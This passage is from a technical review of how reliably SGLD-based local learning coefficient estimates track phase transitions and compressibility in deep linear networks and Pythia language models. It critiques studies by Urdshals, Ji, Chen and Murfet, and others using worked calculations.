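This is enough to refute the general claim that drift in the estimate shows a circuit forming, since that takes only one clear counterexample. It is much weaker evidence about how often the estimate is misleading. Five of the 20 runs had clean jumps, so the true share could be anywhere between about 9% and 49%. Even if the estimate was higher at the jump in all five, that would happen by chance one time in 32 if higher and lower were equally likely.

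The threefold difference in drift may also come from how often features are active. In this model, sparsity normally means the probability that a feature is zero, so features are active 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30% of the time at 0.7. The reconstruction loss averages over active features, so its curvature is roughly 2.3 times higher at 0.3. With the same sampler settings, directions that haven't settled would then contribute up to 2.3 times as much to the estimate, which could account for most of the difference.

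The total drift also differs from what Hoogland and colleagues use. They look for places where the curve flattens or turns, and a curve can drift a long way without doing either. Counting the curve's plateaus at a sparsity of 0.3, where there should be no transition, would test their method more directly.

### What detecting a transition costs

Finding out when a network changes can take far less compute than measuring its LLC accurately. The saddle experiment is the clearest case. Ji and colleagues made a related comparison for 144 components of a language model, calculating each estimate once from all the sampler's steps and once from only the final 60 draws. Leaving out the early steps nearly doubled the typical estimate, but the two rankings of the components had a median correlation of 0.994. They describe their curves over training as a response to sampling for a limited time, and this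 description also fits the 100-step estimates in deep linear networks well.

Smaller changes require more precise estimates. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of chains, so detecting the fall of 1.57 in LM3 takes about 280 times as many chains as detecting the rise of 26.4 in LM1 with the same confidence. If each estimate had a standard error of 1, a fall of 1.57 between two checkpoints would be 1.1 standard errors of the difference. Averaging over five seeds would raise this to 2.5.

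This is a good reason to spend compute on seeds instead of longer chains. Hoogland and colleagues' original curve for the language model took about 2 million sampler steps, or as much compute as 40 training runs. Suppose we instead train five seeds and measure 100 checkpoints of each, running four chains of 100 steps per checkpoint. The sampling takes 200,000 steps, or as much compute as four training runs, and training the extra seeds takes four more runs. The total is a fifth of the compute used for the single curve, and comparing the five curves shows which features recur across seeds.

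Large models, however, take more compute to train than to measure. Training a second Pythia-6.9B would take roughly 75 times as much compute as measuring all 154 checkpoints of the first. Few researchers have that much compute, so they may have to check whether a transition also appears in smaller models trained on the same data. This is a weaker test, since models of different sizes may really develop differently.

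A second measure adds very little compute. Hoogland and colleagues' comparison with two-token statistics needs only forward passes on 5,000 sequences, which take less than half a percent of the compute for one of their original LLC estimates. The measure is most useful if researchers choose it and predict which way it will move before they see the LLC curve. With several seeds, they can use the first run to form a prediction and the others to test it.

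## Are the estimates reliable for models with billions of parameters?

Nobody knows the true LLC of a large language model, and simple arithmetic suggests that the estimates are far from it. The estimates do rise smoothly during training, and they rise as the model becomes harder to compress. Most of the favourable evidence comes from the Pythia study by Urdshals and colleagues. The most detailed criticism comes from Ji and colleagues, who tested the sampler on Pythia-1B.

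### Measuring compressibility

Quantization compresses a network by rounding each weight to one of a few evenly spaced values. Urdshals and colleagues choose a range from −m to m, move any weight outside it to the nearest end, and round the rest. A number n_q sets how fine the grid of values is. For example, with n_q = 16 and m = 0.1, each weight takes one of 15 values spaced 0.014 apart and needs 4 bits.

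For each n_q, they search for the m that gives the lowest loss. The critical n_q is the smallest n_q that raises the loss by no more than 0.5. A model with a high critical n_q is hard to compress. They chose 0.5 because the loss climbs steeply beyond roughly that point. Other tolerances gave similar curves.

Their argument for a link with the LLC compares two volumes. Rounding can move the weights anywhere within a small cell, and a grid of spacing h in d dimensions has cells with a volume of about h^d. For the loss to stay within a tolerance ε, the cell should fit inside the low-loss region, which has a volume of about ε^λ. Setting the two volumes equal gives

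bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

At a fixed tolerance, the number of bits needed should therefore rise linearly with the LLC.

The results for the Pythia models were broadly consistent with this. Over a large part of training, the critical n_q rose almost linearly with the LLC estimate. For each model, a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation in critical n_q among the fitted checkpoints (R² ≥ 0.98).

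### What the fit says about the theory

The formula uses the number of bits, log₂ n_q, but the straight-line fits use n_q itself. An R² of 0.98 isn't enough to tell whether the relationship is linear in n_q or in log₂ n_q, because if n_q doubles over the fitted range, a straight line fits log₂ n_q against n_q with an R² of 0.99.

The formula also can't account for the number of bits. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. This is at most half a bit, since the LLC is at most d/2, but even the coarsest grid, which has three values, is counted as 2 bits in the study. For Pythia-6.9B, an LLC of 300 would contribute 0.00000004 bits per weight. Nearly all of the bits must come from constants that the formula leaves out, so the theory gives a reason to expect a rising line but doesn't explain its slope.

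Comparing volumes is also a shortcut, as Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge. A cell can have the same volume as a long, narrow valley and still stick out of its sides. If half the directions are flat and the other half are quadratic, then at a tolerance of 0.0001 the volumes match at a spacing of 0.1, but the quadratic directions allow a spacing of only about 0.01.

The correlation may have a simpler explanation. Rounding to a grid of spacing Δ acts much like random noise with variance Δ²/12, which raises a quadratic loss by Δ²/24 times the Hessian trace. When the pull towards the checkpoint is much stronger than the loss, the LLC estimate is also proportional to the trace, with a factor of nβ/(2γ). Both measurements could then reflect total curvature without either measuring degeneracy.

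Another experiment by Urdshals and colleagues counts against this explanation, at least in its simplest form. If the pull dominated once the sampler had settled, the LLC estimate should closely track the damage from adding Gaussian noise of the same scale to every weight. They found a more complicated relationship, which they think reflects changes in the size of the weights during training. When they made the noise proportional to each weight, checkpoints with higher LLC estimates tolerated less of it, as expected.

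### The problem of a shared trend

The LLC estimate and the critical n_q both rise during training, and this alone could produce much of the correlation. If two otherwise unrelated measurements followed the same trend, each with random noise a tenth as large as the trend's spread, their R² would be 0.98. Urdshals and colleagues also plotted the critical n_q against the training step, and the curves looked much like those against the LLC. They say this is expected because the LLC increases with the training step.

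The fits leave out some checkpoints, which the plots show as transparent points. If these were omitted because they lay off the line, a high R² is partly a result of the selection. The fits would be more convincing if the range were chosen using one model and then kept the same for the others.

Because of the suspected instability, the study also leaves out the last 37% of the training run, after step 90,000. For Pythia-14M and Pythia-70M, the main quantization results omit step 90,000 as well, because the quantization algorithm failed there. Excluding unstable checkpoints is reasonable when studying normal training. But an unstable period would also be a good test of the relationship between the LLC and the critical n_q, because a steady trend in both could not explain a correlation there.

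Factorization gave weaker support. This method replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones, keeping only its strongest components. Urdshals and colleagues measured the smallest fraction of the parameters that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. The fraction mostly increased with the LLC estimate, but for Pythia-6.9B it levelled off late in training while the estimate kept rising. They suggest this happened because the model's loss starts to climb steeply only after rising by 1 to 1.5, well above the tolerance. That may be right, but Pythia-6.9B is also the largest model in the study.

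They also tried cruder quantization, with m set to the largest weight, and the linear fits were worse. Removing attention heads at random and then retraining gave curves too uneven to compare with the LLC.

A better test would correlate the changes between neighbouring checkpoints. If the critical n_q jumps more than usual wherever the LLC estimate does, a smooth trend can't be the reason. Ji and colleagues show how much difference this can make. They compared SGLD estimates for 144 components of Pythia-1B with a measure of how well the model internally tracks its position in nested brackets:

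| Comparison across checkpoints | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| The two curves as they are | 0.75 |
| After removing a steady trend from the ranks | 0.60 |
| Changes between neighbouring checkpoints | 0.05 |

The last row gives almost no support for the claim that the estimate follows the development of this skill, though the first row would look like good evidence for it. Taking differences amplifies noise, so a low value doesn't prove that the estimate and the skill are unrelated.

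Even a correlation between changes can come from a trend shared across the model. Ji and colleagues found that changes in a component's curvature correlated at 0.51 with changes in how much the model depended on that component, after controlling for loss, weight size and training step. But when they replaced each component's own dependence curve with the median curve for all components, the correlation was still 0.50.

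The same analysis needs no further sampling for the compression study, because the LLC estimates and critical n_q values already exist. It would also help to check whether the training loss or the size of the weights predicts the critical n_q equally well. A stronger test would compare models trained for the same number of steps with different learning rates or amounts of regularization, to see whether those with higher estimates are still harder to compress.

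### What an estimate in the hundreds means

Urdshals and colleagues caution that existing convergence proofs for SGLD don't cover all neural networks, that their estimates depend on the temperature, and that the values are unrealistic. They obtained estimates in the hundreds for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

An estimate such as λ = 300 is unrealistically low for a Pythia model. In theory, describing what a model has learned takes about λ·log₂ n bits, where n is the number of training examples. Pythia trained on 146 million sequences, so λ = 300 gives about 8,100 bits, or one kilobyte. The formula leaves out a constant that could be large, but a kilobyte is hard to believe for a model that has learned grammar, facts and some programming.

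The choice of nβ may explain why the estimates are in the hundreds for every model size. The table gives the average rise in loss that different estimates imply at nβ = 30. All the figures are calculated, and the last row assumes a checkpoint loss of 2.5.

| LLC estimate | Average rise in loss (nats per token) | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.5 | The tolerance in the compression tests |
| 100 | 3.3 | Typical probability of the correct token falls 28-fold |
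| 250 | 8.3 | Guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens |

A badly damaged language model does about as well as uniform guessing, whatever its size. If the sampler damages every model this badly, the estimates will all be around 250, even if the true LLCs differ by a factor of a thousand. Estimates can also exceed 250, because a damaged model can be confidently wrong and do worse than guessing.

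These figures depend on how the loss is averaged. Urdshals and colleagues describe it as the usual cross-entropy per token, the convention used here, but elsewhere they suggest treating a whole context of 2,048 tokens as one data point. If the code summed the loss over each context, an estimate of 100 would mean a rise of only 0.0016 per token, and the sampled models would be almost as good as the checkpoint. Publishing the average sampled loss next to each estimate would show which convention the code used.

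Under the per-token convention, it is misleading to call samples this far from the checkpoint "local". The compression tests stay within a loss increase of 0.5, so the correlation also compares estimates and compression results from different parts of the loss landscape.

### Whether the chains have settled

The chains for the larger models may be too short for the pull towards the checkpoint to have much effect. In plain SGLD, the pull removes a fraction ηγ/2 of a weight's displacement from the checkpoint at each step, so it takes about 2/(ηγ) steps to have a large effect. The table applies this estimate to the settings for the Pythia models, which all used γ = 300.

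| Model | Steps over which the pull acts (calculated) | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 7 | 200 |
| Pythia-31M and 70M | 22 | 200 |
| Pythia-160M and 410M | 67 | 200 |
| Pythia-1B and 1.4B | 220 | 100 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 670 | 100 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2,200 | 100 |

For Pythia-6.9B, a plain SGLD chain would undo only about 4% of a displacement in 100 steps. By then, the weights would have spread by about 0.017 in flat directions, compared with 0.058 once the chain has settled, so the estimate would depend as much on the step size and chain length as on γ.

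Urdshals and colleagues used preconditioned SGLD, so these numbers don't apply directly. The pull would affect a weight within 100 steps if that weight's own step size were 22 times larger. They don't report the step sizes of individual weights, so it is unclear whether the chains settled. Running the sampler on one Pythia-6.9B checkpoint for 1,000 steps would take about 35 H200-hours and show whether the loss has really levelled off.

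Settled chains would have a different problem. With γ = 300, a settled chain would move each weight in a flat direction by about 0.058. That is two to four times the size of a typical weight in Pythia-1B, which is between about 0.013 and 0.024, going by the displacements that Ji and colleagues report.

Chain length may also affect the shape of the curves. The LLC estimate rose smoothly with training for every model except the three smallest, whose chains also have the most time to settle. Small models may really develop differently, or short chains may hide irregularities in the larger ones. A quick test would be to cut the chains for Pythia-14M to a few steps and see whether its curve becomes smoother.

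Later work on Pythia used much longer chains. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used about 5,500 steps per chain for Pythia-14M (100 draws, 55 steps apart), compared with 200 in the compression study. It measured susceptibilities, so its results don't show whether longer chains would change the LLC estimates.

### Temperature as a resolution dial

The effective inverse temperature nβ affects the result in practice, although in principle it should have little influence, because the formula multiplies by nβ to cancel its effect on the samples. To explain this, Chen and Murfet (2025) argue in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that nβ acts like the resolution of a microscope, with low values showing only the coarse structure of what a model has learned.

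Their argument starts with a table of probabilities that has a row for every context and a column for every possible next token. The singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra, splits a suitably scaled version of this table into separate patterns in the text, called modes, and gives each one a strength. For two tokens that only ever occur together, the strength is the square root of the pair's probability. A pair with a probability of one in 10,000 has a strength of 0.01, and a one-in-a-million pair has a strength of 0.001.

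Chen and Murfet then remove all the modes below some cutoff and ask how much the LLC estimate could change. For a fixed step size, they prove that with enough data the change is very likely to be less than about

nβ · [Q·A/(γ/nβ − M) + 2B]

Here A bounds how much removing the weak modes changes the gradient, and B bounds how much it changes the loss. Q is the steepest slope on the sampler's path, and M is the largest curvature. If A and B are small, the sampler gives nearly the same results on the full data as on the simplified version. Raising nβ loosens the bound, so weaker modes can begin to affect the estimate.

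A half-trained network may be close to a minimum of a simplified loss that includes only the patterns it has learned so far, which would help explain why the method works at checkpoints that aren't minima. Chen and Murfet consider this explanation more plausible than the alternative but don't prove it.

The theorem may not apply to real language models, because it requires the curvature M to be less than γ/(nβ). In the paper's own Pythia-6.9B experiments, nβ = 10 and γ = 300, so the limit is 30. With nβ = 30, as in the compression study, the limit falls to 10. The authors found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but they cite an estimate of 150 for a small image classifier.

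The condition also means that the pull is stronger than the loss in every direction. For a quadratic loss, each direction then contributes less than 1/4 to the estimate, when it should contribute 1/2. The theorem therefore covers only samplers that would estimate less than half the correct value for that loss.

Measurements on Pythia-1B support the idea that the LLC estimate depends on the resolution. Ji and colleagues calculated how the curvature of each component would contribute to its estimate at different ratios of nβ to γ. The estimate grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in the ratio in the upper part of their main range, and faster still beyond it, as shallower directions began to count. It would have leveled off if it were approaching a definite value, so no temperature in that range stands out as the right one.

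Urdshals and colleagues compare checkpoints only under fixed settings. This is reasonable if the curve is meant to show how complexity develops at one resolution, but it doesn't guarantee that the true LLCs are in the same order as the estimates.

For example, suppose one checkpoint has 100 steep directions with a curvature of 1,000, and a later one has 1,000 shallow directions with a curvature of 1. All other directions are flat. With γ = 300, the estimates for settled chains are:

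| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate at nβ = 30 | 49.5 | 45.5 |
| Estimate at nβ = 300 | 50 | 250 |
| True LLC | 50 | 500 |

At nβ = 30, the LLC appears to fall slightly when it has actually risen tenfold. This example is extreme, but it shows that keeping the settings fixed is not enough. The curve also has to have a similar shape at other temperatures.

Researchers have already used very different temperatures for the same family of models:

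| Study | Model | nβ | γ | Step size | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdshals and colleagues | Pythia-14M | 30 | 300 | 10⁻³ | 200 |
| *Towards Spectroscopy* | Pythia-14M | 3 | 300 | 10⁻⁵ | about 5,500 |
| Urdshals and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | 30 | 300 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 |
| Chen and Murfet | Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 300 | 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ | 100 |

None of these studies reports the same LLC curve at several temperatures. Measuring ten Pythia-6.9B checkpoints at nβ = 3 and nβ = 10 would take about 70 H200-hours at the existing chain length. If the curves rise and level off at the same training steps as at nβ = 30, comparisons between checkpoints of the same run would be much more trustworthy.

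### The sampler on Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues asked whether the sampler stays close enough to a checkpoint to describe the trained model. They used a task in which Pythia-1B must close nested brackets, and defined a region where its predictions hardly change. There, the loss may change by at most 0.1, accuracy by at most two percentage points, and each weight matrix by at most half its typical size.

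They ran the sampler on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints each. With γ = 100 and nβ at its theoretical value of 636, none of the 48 chains ended inside the region. The typical displacement was about three times the size of the weights at the smaller of two step sizes and seven times at the larger.

Depending on the temperature and step size, 21 to 24 of the 24 combinations of target and checkpoint gave negative estimates. The median was −172 at nβ = 636 and the smaller step size. The gradient steps had trained the model on the bracket task, so its loss fell below the checkpoint's. For the full model at the end of training, the loss on closing brackets fell from 1.38 to 0.81.

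This failure probably depends partly on the task. The dataset had only 128 strings, so 160 steps with batches of eight pass over it ten times. Pythia-1B could also still improve a lot, since it predicted the correct closing bracket only about 60% of the time. When the sampler uses ordinary text from a huge dataset, as in the compression study, the model has less to gain from a few hundred gradient steps.

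A stronger pull toward the checkpoint doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the displacement to 5% of a typical weight requires a pull strength γ of about 700,000. At nβ = 636, a direction would then need a curvature of about 1,100 for the loss to affect the sampler as much as the pull does. Most directions are flatter than that, so the sampler's movement along them would reflect only the balance between the pull and the sampler's noise.

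In a larger set of runs, Ji and colleagues used nβ = 1.77 and a very weak pull at all 154 checkpoints. At the final checkpoint, sampling raised the full model's loss from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.8 of uniform guessing. Removing the loss gradient from the sampler raised the loss only slightly further, to 11.59, so the sampler's movement came almost entirely from the noise.

When the sampler damages the model this badly, the sampled loss is similar at every checkpoint. The estimate is then roughly nβ times the difference between a constant and the checkpoint's loss, so it rises whenever training reduces the loss. Across the 154 checkpoints, the full-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the checkpoint's loss. A smooth LLC curve could therefore contain little information beyond what is already in the loss curve.

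This explanation is weaker from step 2,000 onwards, where the curves in the compression study by Urdshals and colleagues begin. A constant sampled loss accounted for 86% and 92% of the variation in the two versions of the bracket task, but for only 18% and 49% from that step onwards. Also, if the sampled loss were constant at nβ = 30, the estimate would rise by only 30 when the training loss fell by 1. Any rise beyond that must come from a change in the sampled loss.

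Ji and colleagues used plain SGLD, a different dataset and different temperatures, so their results don't directly show whether the compression study's estimates are reliable. Still, with the step size and γ that the compression study used for Pythia-1B, plain SGLD would move a weight in a flat direction by about 0.044 in 100 steps, which is two to three times the typical size of a weight. Preconditioning would change this figure, so the next experiment should repeat Ji and colleagues' test with preconditioned SGLD on ordinary text.

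### Measuring closer to the checkpoint

Ji and colleagues propose discarding any sample that leaves the region where predictions hold. They also score each sample against the checkpoint's own predictions, much as Furman and Lau did for deep linear networks.

When measured this way at the end of training, the estimates tended to be higher for components whose removal changed the model's predictions more, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, though that test had just 177 scored positions. Both correlations rose, to 0.86 and 0.56, when the sampler moved all weights by the same absolute amount, so the ranking depends on how the sampler scales its steps.

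But at this distance, the estimate provides almost no information beyond ordinary curvature. When Ji and colleagues moved the weights by 2.5% of their typical size, a quadratic formula predicted the average loss rise to within 0.04%. Their local estimates ranked the components in nearly the same order as the trace of the Fisher information matrix did (rank correlation 0.997). These measurements showed hardly any sign of degeneracy that second derivatives can't detect.

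Measuring a smaller part of a network doesn't necessarily make the sampler more reliable. In a small network studied in *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), the estimate for a whole block was stable at 147 ± 2, but the estimate for a single unit that had stopped contributing was negative, and no choice of settings corrected it.

### Checking the estimate against the variance

Some of these problems would show up in the variation of the sampled losses. If the volume law holds where the sampler is, the excess loss has mean λ/(nβ) and variance λ/(nβ)². Multiplying the variance by (nβ)² should therefore give the same λ as the usual formula. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* develops this variance estimate for checkpoints in the middle of training, because the estimate doesn't need a baseline loss.

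The two estimates differ when the pull is too strong. A quadratic direction that contributes s/2 to the usual estimate, where s is between 0 and 1, contributes s²/2 to the variance estimate. For a curvature of 2 at the Pythia settings, s is 1/6, so the direction contributes 0.083 to the usual estimate and 0.014 to the variance estimate. A slope in the loss also makes them differ, because it lowers the usual estimate and raises the variance estimate by the same amount.

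Minibatch noise adds to the variance and has to be subtracted. The paper does this by measuring the loss on several batches at each set of sampled weights. In five small networks trained on handwritten digits, the corrected estimate fell and then rose again late in training, while the uncorrected one kept falling. At one checkpoint, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance.

Noise should matter less for Pythia because nβ is much lower. If the loss varies between sequences with a standard deviation of 0.5, batches of 32 add only about 7 to the variance estimate at nβ = 30. Researchers could therefore make a rough comparison from the losses they already recorded. If a chain hasn't settled, though, a steady drift in its loss would also inflate the variance estimate. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a language model.
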